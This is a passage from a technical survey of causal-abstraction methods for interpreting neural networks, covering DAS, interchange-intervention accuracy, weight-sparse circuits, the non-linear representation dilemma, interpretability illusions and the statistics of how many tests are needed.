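For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then reads off the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, the researchers vary the letters. Suppose the base question labels its choices A, B, C and D, while the source question labels them P, Q, R and S and has its right answer second. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

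Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) reported results from an open competition on the same benchmark. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions while learning the alignment. The table gives the best IIA from any layer, and a dash means the team submitted no result.

| Task | Variable | Gemma-2 2B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, extended DAS |
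|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object's colour | Position | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| | Letter | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| School science questions | Position | 88% | 84% | – |
| | Letter | 94% | 99% | – |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| | Country | 67% | 64% | 79% |
| | Language | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Carried one | 35% | 65% | 65% |

The extended methods clearly improved the scores for facts about cities, but Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible alignment maps can find variables the network doesn't have.

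The weakest results are for carrying the one. In one test, the base is 17 + 25, which carries a one, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the network used the school method, replacing the base's carried digit with the source's would change its answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues judged Gemma's results to be at chance and saw only faint signs of success for Llama. They suggest the networks may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that DAS can't find. The first explanation would fit Anthropic's finding that Claude adds by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit.

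The benchmark also compared DAS with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations down into features without using a high-level model. Mueller and colleagues used the high-level model only afterwards, to choose among those features. For the position variable in colour questions in Llama, choosing among sparse autoencoder features scored 65%, choosing among ordinary neurons scored 73%, and DAS scored 91%. Current methods seem to find a variable much more reliably when researchers already know which one they want.

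In these studies, Llama-3.1 8B is the largest network with a tested high-level model, and school science questions are the hardest task. The match between the high-level model and the network is good but not exact. The largest open-weight networks have more than a hundred times as many parameters as Llama-3.1 8B. Anthropic's Texas and California experiment used a larger commercial language model, but it didn't measure how often a high-level model predicts the results of a whole set of swaps.

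Calling this a high-level model of answering science questions also overstates what it does. It looks up the position of the right answer in a table, without any scientific reasoning, so anyone simulating it must already know the answer. Mueller and colleagues also left out every question the network got wrong, so the model doesn't help predict the network's mistakes. If a high-level model has to include the reasoning behind an answer, Alpaca's price comparison is arguably the harder case, and Alpaca is nearly as large.

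### Training a network to match the high-level model

Researchers can also start with the high-level model and train a network to follow it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* calls this interchange intervention training (IIT), and it is the method that repaired the second AND network in one step. It minimises

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}_{\theta}, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big),$$

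where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. DAS keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment, while IIT keeps the alignment fixed and adjusts the network. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is guaranteed to pass every one of these swaps. The reverse isn't true: the repaired AND network passes every swap but still has some loss, because its outputs are right without being certain.

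One of the test tasks uses a square of four handwritten digits. The top left digit is a pointer to one of the other three. It points to the top right digit if it is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. If the top row is 5 and 2 and the bottom row is 8 and 3, the answer is 8. The high-level model reads the four digits and follows the pointer, and IIT trains the network to keep each digit in its own group of neurons. On this task and two language tasks, networks trained with IIT generalised better and matched their high-level models more closely than networks trained with two standard alternatives.

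Interchange intervention training (IIT) requires someone to know a suitable algorithm before training starts, and nobody can write one for everything a chatbot does. IIT also changes the network, so researchers can't use it to explain how an existing network works.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made networks simpler without choosing an algorithm first. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a given task while everything else was frozen at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

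In one task, a language model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the model that does this has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. With the rest of the network frozen, a person could step through these nine connections using the real weights, which comes close to meeting Lipton's strict test for this one task.

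Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The complete model, with nothing frozen, made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error that nobody would expect from the task alone supports an explanation more strongly than a high score on familiar inputs does.

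Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by freezing or removing units instead of measuring IIA. They acknowledge that this test of faithfulness is imperfect and that stricter interventions are necessary. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way.

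The researchers also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the activation of the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and both experiments used networks with only four layers.

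Explaining how a network does a few chosen tasks is also much easier than explaining the whole network, even when the network is sparse. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from one of OpenAI's sparse models and recorded where its predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then checked the rule on new text. Only 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Many of the other weights have effects almost too small to measure, but even among the weights that matter most, only about a quarter had a rule that passed.

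## Can a model that scores well still be wrong or empty?

A high IIA is evidence for a high-level model only if a wrong model would have scored lower. The control run with random parameters in the Alpaca study suggested that some of the score can come from the search for an alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any alignment map, then under fairly mild assumptions a high-level model fits the network perfectly whenever it gives the same answers.

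DAS avoids this result by allowing only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function of them.

### An alignment map that contains the answers

The AND network that was always right but had an IIA of 81.25% is small enough to show the trick. It has four possible inputs, so without interventions its first layer is only ever in one of four states. Suppose the alignment map gives each state a code with two identical entries:

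| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | (4, 4) |

Let the first entry stand for $V_1$ and the second for $V_2$. Each entry alone identifies the whole input, so the first determines the value of $V_1$ and the second determines the value of $V_2$.

We can now repeat a swap that failed before, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Replacing the first entry of the base's code gives (3, 2). No input has this code, so we can have the map translate it back into any activations. The high-level model predicts "true", so we choose $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$, which makes the output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or true. Choosing suitable activations for all twelve mixed codes like this one raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network.

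The same codes also work for a stranger high-level model if we choose different activations for some of the mixed codes. In this model, one variable records whether the two inputs match, the other records whether the first input is true, and the output is true if both variables are true. The score no longer depends on how the network computes AND, because the map has the high-level model's answers built into it.

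Sutter and colleagues extend this construction to large networks, one layer at a time. They need five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable: some setting of the activations makes it the clear winner.
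4. The network has enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The first two assumptions let the map give every ordinary state a code in which each entry identifies the input. A continuous activation can take more values than there are inputs in any list, so there are always enough codes. The third assumption ensures that the map can send every mixed code to activations that produce the high-level model's answer, and the fourth ensures that there is enough room to do this. The fifth covers runs without any swap, where the map can't change the output.

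Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, even though networks often discard information. The proof requires activations to be exact real numbers instead of rounded ones. The researchers also checked small trained networks ten times on 1.28 million inputs and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in some language models, though earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

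Philosophers have met a similar problem in explaining what it takes for a physical system to run a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early theories required only a mapping between the system's states and the program's. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to meet. For example, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that under such a theory every ordinary physical object runs every simple program. One response was to require that the mapping also preserve causes and effects, as causal abstraction does. The theorem implies that this requirement is not enough unless something also limits the mapping.

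### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of varying complexity and tested them on new examples. For the nonlinear maps, they used small neural networks that can run exactly in reverse, because the swapped activations have to be translated back before the rest of the original network can use them.

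In their language task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The correct next word is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. They tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest ever learned the task.

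With a nonlinear map, all four networks had an IIA of 100% before any training, with random parameters. They couldn't do the task yet, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that is always right. The largest network started getting answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had an IIA close to 100% at every stage. Oddly, the two smallest networks had a lower IIA after full training than before it.

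They also revisited the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS. An untrained network reached an IIA of more than 80% with the most complex map, compared with about 50% for guessing. In trained networks, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which looks like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so their scores gave no such evidence.

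One high-level model, which stores only the identity of the first object, had an IIA near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small. When they trained a map on 1,000 examples, it succeeded on more than 99% of the swaps in those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%. So even flexible maps may rule out some high-level models if they are limited to what people can train in practice.

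The most revealing experiment used networks whose algorithm they had chosen in advance. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. There are two natural high-level models:

- **Unfactored:** check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answer true if either check succeeds.
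- **Factored:** check whether the middle pair matches, check whether either outer pair matches, and answer true if both checks succeed.

They are related in the same way as $ab + bc$ and $b(a + c)$. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow each model, then tested both high-level models on both networks. These are the approximate scores in the second layer, where the training had placed the variables:

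| Network trained to follow | Alignment map | IIA of unfactored model | IIA of factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| Unfactored | Nonlinear | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Factored | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| Factored | Nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right model both times, and nonlinear maps couldn't tell them apart.

### Can a limit on the map restore the test?

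That table is a good argument for using only linear maps, but it shows a favourable case. Training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, where a linear map was bound to recover it. Ordinary networks aren't arranged this way, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store some sequences nonlinearly, and that language models do the same with grammatical structure.

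A linear map would miss a variable that the network uses if no flat subspace separates that variable from everything else. A curved representation doesn't always cause this problem. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but a flat, two-dimensional subspace can contain the whole circle, so DAS can still swap it.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss real variables, unrestricted maps can find any variable anywhere, and there is no accepted principle for choosing how complex a map to allow between these extremes. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear map because its IIA on the language task roughly followed Pythia's own improvement during training, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so the map may have learned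 part of the task itself. Researchers who use probes to read information from activations had much the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

Testing maps on unfamiliar cases seems more promising. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. Maps for untrained networks passed, so an ordinary test set was too easy. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter network. For the trained network, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the linear one did reasonably well. This agrees with the Alpaca results, where alignments transferred for the real network but not for the random one.

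A test of this kind also fits what Geiger and colleagues argue about representation. On a common philosophical view, an internal state represents something because of its role in a working system, including its causes and effects. They warn that lax rules about mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and suggest judging such claims by generalisation and prediction. The codes for the AND network do badly by that standard, because a fifth input would add eight mixed codes and the first twelve choices would give no guidance about where to send them.

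The relaxed standard of simulatability is another reason to limit the alignment map. A person can step through a two-variable model without stepping through the map. If the map is itself a neural network, the high-level model may be easy to simulate only because the difficult computation is in the map. It seems reasonable to ask for a simple map as well as a simple model, or at least to report how complicated the map is.

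### One network, several descriptions

More than one high-level model can fit a network, even without an overly complex map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several different subspaces of it.

Two different models of the same network can both score well, and often this is harmless. For example, one model of Alpaca's price comparison has a variable for the lower bound only, and another has variables for both bounds. Both can be right, because the first just describes the process in less detail. It is more serious when two models disagree about what causes what.

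Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the task of comparing two pairs, here with yes-or-no inputs. There are four possibilities:

| First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| no | yes | false |
| no | no | true |

Any two columns determine the third, so high-level models can use different columns as their variables. One model uses the first two and compares them to get the answer. Another uses the first and third. It records whether the first pair of inputs matches, separately computes the answer from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. A reversible translation turns each model's states into the other's.

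Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is false. In the first model, changing "first pair matches" to "no" doesn't change the second pair, and the answer becomes true. In the second model, the same change doesn't affect the answer, because nothing depends on that variable. The first comparison therefore affects the output in one model but not in the other, even though the models give the same output for every input and each is an exact transformation of the other.

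Both models can be right because they treat different operations as changing a single variable. Changing "first pair matches" in the second model corresponds to changing *both* comparisons in the first. So the question "Does the network use the first comparison?" has no answer until we specify what stays fixed.

Restricting the alignment map helps here too. Computing the answer from the two comparisons is nonlinear, so a rotation generally can't turn one set of variables into the other. If the network stores the two comparisons in separate directions, that favours the first model. But choosing this way assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Either model will do for predicting outputs, but they lead to different decisions about which internal fact to monitor or change.

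### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) called such cases "interpretability illusions". In Sutter and colleagues' summary, changing a subspace can alter the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

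A network with three activations is enough to show how. It takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad o = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The number reaches the output through $h_3$. The first activation also records the number but isn't connected to the output, and the second is strongly connected to the output but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher swaps the sum $h_1 + h_2$ and keeps the difference $h_1 - h_2$ fixed. This is an ordinary linear swap of the kind DAS performs. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the sum changes from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so $h_1$ becomes 3 and $h_2$ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had swapped the number itself. The same happens for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

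Setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero leaves every ordinary output unchanged, so the successful swap doesn't show that the network carries its number through them. The swap works because it copies information from an activation that has no effect into one that is normally inactive.

One could try to rule this out by forbidding states that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange interventions already use only values that arise on actual inputs. That is true of the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which equals 5 when the input is 5, but not of $h_2$ alone, which is never 2. A stricter rule would forbid combinations of values that no input produces, but it would also forbid the correct swap. Replacing $h_3$ alone gives the state (1, 0, 5), which never occurs on an actual input because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are normally equal. Almost any useful swap creates some mismatch of this kind.

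Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. This seems partly right in the three-activation example. The high-level model, "output the input", is correct, and someone who simulates it will make no mistakes. The error is about where in the network the computation happens. Researchers can look for such errors by repeating the swap while holding normally silent activations at their usual values. In this example, holding $h_2$ at zero returns the output to 1, and the swap's effect disappears.

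### Failures that IIA missed in a 2026 benchmark

IIA compares only outputs, and it tests only the parts of the network that the alignment map covers. Measuring how much these limits matter requires systems where the right explanations are already known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of ten. In one, the low-level model is a simulation of 128 gas particles and the high-level model is a gas law. Others include predators and prey, heat flow, a gene network, a simple adding circuit, the MOS 6502 computer chip, and a small transformer that ranks numbers by size.

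For each system, they also made wrong versions, for example by reversing the ranking rule, fixing one bit of the chip's main register at zero, or compressing the gas until the gas law no longer held. They then tested more than thirty metrics to see which gave low error to the right explanations and high error to the wrong ones. Metrics that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs, or the information stored inside the system were all unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best.

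The best of these was their own Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation used for exact abstraction, it is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\nu}(Y),\ \tau(\mathcal{N}_{\mu}(Y))\big)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is a high-level intervention, $\mu$ is a matching low-level one, $Y$ is the set of variables to compare, and $D$ measures how far apart the two results are. A perfect explanation scores zero. The formula resembles the graded definition of abstraction by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, with a distance in place of a similarity. In practice, it differs from IIA in several ways:

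- It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs.
- It often changes several variables at once.
- It can set variables to values that no ordinary input would produce.
- It sometimes adds random noise to unmapped parts of the system. The explanation treats these parts as irrelevant, so the noise should have no effect.

Méloux and colleagues planted six subtle failures in small artificial systems. Most of the wrong versions look perfect in ordinary use. The table shows which metrics reliably distinguished each wrong version from the right one over 100 runs.

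| Planted failure | IIA | CAE without noise test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource scales the output | missed | missed | caught |
| Unmapped parts form a backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| The intermediate variable has the wrong value | missed | caught | caught |
| The model includes a causal link that doesn't exist | caught | caught | caught |
| The rule is wrong for a value that never occurs | caught | caught | caught |
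| The model leaves out a causal link that does exist | missed | caught | caught |

The noise test can expose the backup path, which swapping $m$ misses. In the high-level model, the output $y$ copies an intermediate value $m$. In the faulty system, $y$ is also 1 whenever exactly one of two unmapped parts, $a$ and $b$, is 1. Both are normally 0, so the path stays inactive and every swap of $m$ gives the predicted result. When the noise test sets $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0, $y$ becomes 1 even if $m$ is 0.

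The wrong intermediate value is a more debatable failure. The real system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The supposedly wrong model computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. If the source input is 3, a swap puts 6 into the real system and 9 into the model, and both output 9, so the mismatch does not lower IIA. But if we translate every low-level value of $m$ into a high-level value 1.5 times as large, so that 6 becomes 9, the "wrong" model becomes an exact abstraction. It is wrong only because Méloux and colleagues fixed the translation of values in advance. When researchers leave that translation open, as they usually do with language models, the mismatch looks more like a change of units than an error.

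Two of the IIA results seem inconsistent with its usual definition. In the last row, the real system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while the faulty model computes $y = 3x + 2$ directly from the input. With a base of 1 and a source of 3, swapping $m$ changes the system's output to 11, but the model still predicts 5. A standard interchange test should catch this failure and miss the rule for a value that never occurs, since swaps only use values that do occur. The benchmark reports the opposite in both cases, so its version of IIA may differ from the one in other studies. Under the standard definition, IIA would still catch two failures and miss four, but it would miss a different set of four.

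When researchers stack one abstraction on another, they can bound the total error by adding the CAE of each step. Suppose they describe a network with a detailed circuit at an error of 0.02, then summarise the circuit with a simpler model at an error of 0.03. Méloux and colleagues prove that the simpler model's error as a description of the network is at most 0.05, for one standard measure of distance and compatible ways of choosing interventions. This could help people who want to simulate a system at more than one level of detail.

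The benchmark is weaker evidence about the noise test than its overall results suggest. In most of the ten systems, the explanation leaves nothing unmapped, so the test has nothing to disturb. The evidence for the test comes mainly from the first two planted failures. The only neural network among the ten systems is also unusual because it was never trained, and a compiler wrote its parameters directly from a short program.

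Applying the CAE to a trained language model would be harder. Most of Alpaca's activations weren't mapped to the price variables, and these presumably include information the network needs to read the question and write an answer. Adding strong noise to them would probably ruin the output even if the high-level model were right about the comparison. Researchers would have to decide which unmapped activations should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, and how much to disturb them.

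The CAE also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still design a map complicated enough to pass. The noise test, the changes to several variables at once, and the requirement that each low-level variable belong to at most one high-level variable make this harder but don't rule it out.

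## How high must interchange-intervention accuracy be?

The high-level models described so far have interchange-intervention accuracies (IIA) ranging from 35% to 100%, and researchers haven't agreed on how high the score must be before someone can rely on a model. A single threshold for every network and task is hard to defend, because an IIA of 90% can be weak evidence for one high-level model and strong evidence for another. It is easier to justify a threshold for one stated use, since it follows from how often the person can accept being wrong.

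Méloux and colleagues come closest to proposing a general threshold. After rescaling error metrics to run from 0 to 1, they propose that a good metric should give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a wrong one an error of at least 0.15. They chose these values to compare metrics on explanations they already knew to be right or wrong, and the values don't work as a test of an unknown explanation. For example, one of their wrong explanations ranks a list of numbers by size correctly, except that it gives the first number the highest rank whenever that number is the smallest. In a list of 15 different random numbers, this happens one time in 15, so the explanation is wrong on less than 7% of inputs, and anyone who judged it by that share would accept it.

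### Chance, untrained networks and rival models

A score needs a baseline, which is the score that a worthless explanation would get on the same tests. In the AND network with an IIA of 81.25%, a network that always answered "false" would have scored 75%. To compare scores across tasks, one can calculate how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score the high-level model covers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

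For the AND network this is 6.25/25, or 25%.

The result depends on the choice of baseline. Alpaca's high-level model with two boundaries had an IIA of 86%, and the study of Alpaca supplies several baselines for it:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Share of the remaining distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation of the activations | 50% | 72% |
| Network with random parameters | up to 69% | at least 55% |
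| Rival model: midpoint of the range | 70% | 53% |
| Rival model: the range itself | 72% | 50% |

One untrained network is a thin comparison, because another set of random parameters might have scored higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a whole family of networks with randomised parameters. Researchers repeat the full search for an alignment on each of them and count how many score at least as high as the real network. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is that count, the p-value is

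$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}.$$

If 19 random networks all score lower than the real one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/20, the conventional 5% threshold. This comparison would have exposed the nonlinear alignment maps that reached 100% on untrained networks. But passing it only shows that the search alone doesn't explain the score, and the high-level model could still be the wrong one for the trained network.

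A rival high-level model is the more demanding baseline. If two high-level models predict the same result for 95% of the swaps in a test set, and one of them is exactly right, the other will still score 95%. Researchers can calculate this overlap before they run the network, because it depends only on the two high-level models and the chosen swaps. They can then add swaps on which the rivals disagree, since only those help to decide between them.

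*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a baseline for the alignment that requires no learning. It copies the source's entire internal state into the base run at the place where DAS found its subspace. Learned parts of the state often have more effect than the whole, though a part would be expected to have less. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction learned by DAS moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did.

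This can happen because the effects of separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the output by +3 and the rest moves it by −2, the whole moves it by +1. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, so training favours the +3 part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, so that DAS had to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared. At some places in the networks, the learned direction changed the output although copying the whole state had no clear effect. A success there shows what someone can make the network do, which may differ from what it normally does.

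Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) often misses swaps that push the output too far, because a swap that pushes it three times too far counts as a success just like one that barely tips it towards the predicted answer. Reporting the score for swapping the whole state beside the score for the learned swap would help. The comparison is clearest in tasks where the predicted answer is always the source's own answer. For Alpaca's upper bound, copying the whole state would also carry over information about the lower bound, so a difference between the two scores would be harder to interpret.

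### Different tests make different claims

IIA is an average, and somebody has to choose what to average over. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes this choice into the definition of the score:

$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\,\sim\,\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[Z].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs $X$, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions $I$, and $Z$ is 1 when the two models disagree after an intervention and 0 otherwise.

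In one experiment, Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then made reduced versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. The reduced networks take the place of the high-level model, although nobody could simulate them by hand. Each test ran the original and a reduced network on one image while replacing the values of some of the 256 units with their values from another image. Each unit had either a 10% or a 50% chance of having its value replaced.

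| How the reduced network keeps 256 units | IIA, 10% chance of replacement | IIA, 50% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the other units into them | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeps the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Keeps units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

If the threshold were 95%, all three networks, including the one that keeps units at random, would pass the gentle test and fail the harsh one. The gentle test is probably easy because both networks usually still give the original digit when only a tenth of the units change. The two columns measure different things, so neither is the "true" score, but the second is more relevant for studying large changes to the network.

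The score can also depend on how researchers measure disagreement. In a separate comparison with a 50% chance of replacement, Asiaee got 67.4% by checking whether the top answers matched and 57.8% by comparing the probabilities of all ten digits. With gentler replacement, the two measures gave similar scores.

The score also depends on which inputs researchers test. If they leave out the ones the network gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues did, the score describes only the network's correct answers.

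### How many tests are enough?

Once researchers have chosen the distribution, they have to estimate the average from a limited number of tests. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds whatever the true score is. After $n$ independent tests, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. A margin of one percentage point then requires

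$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400 \text{ tests}.$$

A margin of five points takes only 738, because the number of tests grows with the square of the precision.

Some published evaluations are much smaller. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages its scores over 400 test cases and reports standard errors. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so its margin for 400 tests is a cautious 6.8 points. At a true score of 90%, the ordinary standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about three points. Both calculations assume independent tests, but ten thousand pairs built from the same hundred inputs are not independent. They measure accuracy on the task much less precisely than accuracy on those hundred inputs.

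Hoeffding's margin also assumes that researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, they may check the score after 100 tests and again after 500, then stop when it seems high enough. Each check gives them another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true score. This guarantee holds however often researchers check the score and whenever they stop.

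The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. The interval after $n$ tests gets a share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these shares add up to $\delta$ because the sum of $1/n^2$ over all whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$. The freedom to keep looking is expensive. After 5,000 tests, the margin is 4.6 points instead of 1.9, and a margin of one point takes about 139,000 tests.

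Asiaee gets narrower intervals with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the true score is above 90%. If the score is 90% or lower, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each failure takes away 45% of it. Starting with 62 successes in a row therefore brings the gambler past $20, which rules out a score of 90% or less with 95% confidence. The method needs fewer samples when failures are rare, whereas the Hoeffding margin is the same for any score.

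On the gentle MNIST test, it took 93 tests by betting and 1,219 by the Hoeffding sequence to establish that the network with merged units scored at least 90%. Establishing a score of at least 95% took 342 and 9,849 tests, respectively. The network with randomly kept units also reached 90%, after 249 tests. No reduced network reached 90% on the harsh test.

Asiaee's other main experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". It measured recovery, not IIA. The network ran on an altered sentence with a few attention heads restored to their values from the original sentence, and recovery was the share of its preference for the right name that came back. Restoring sets of 3 to 13 heads recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of that preference. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about seven points with the Hoeffding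 sequence and half a point with betting. For the set of 13 heads, betting established recovery of at least 90% after 102 tests and at least 95% after 357.

Three heads recovered 96.4%, almost as much as thirteen did. Even a very precise score can fail to show which set of components more fully explains what the network does.

Researchers who use DAS often try many candidate layers and tokens and report the best result, which tends to be too high because the scores are noisy. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a fixed number of tests, a margin of one point then requires about 41,500 tests per candidate instead of 18,400. Alternatively, researchers can choose the best candidate on one set of inputs and measure its score on another.

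### Rare failures

Suppose a high-level model is wrong on a fraction $p$ of tests. The probability that $n$ independent tests all miss the error is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Finding an error that occurs in one test in a hundred takes about 300 tests, and finding one that occurs in one test in a million takes about three million.

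Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship with the faulty ranking rule. They compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers, so the error became rarer as the lists grew. The number of tests needed to detect it 95% of the time rose in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 tests per number. They conclude that the number of tests needed to find an error depends on how rare it is, not on the network's depth or width. Each test still takes more compute on a larger network, and people may use larger networks on a wider range of inputs, where rare errors have more places to occur.

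By the same formula, if $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a perfect score on 400 tests is compatible with a failure rate of 0.75%. Méloux and colleagues needed only about 30 interventions to tell wrong explanations from right ones in most of their systems, but those wrong explanations failed often. Thirty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

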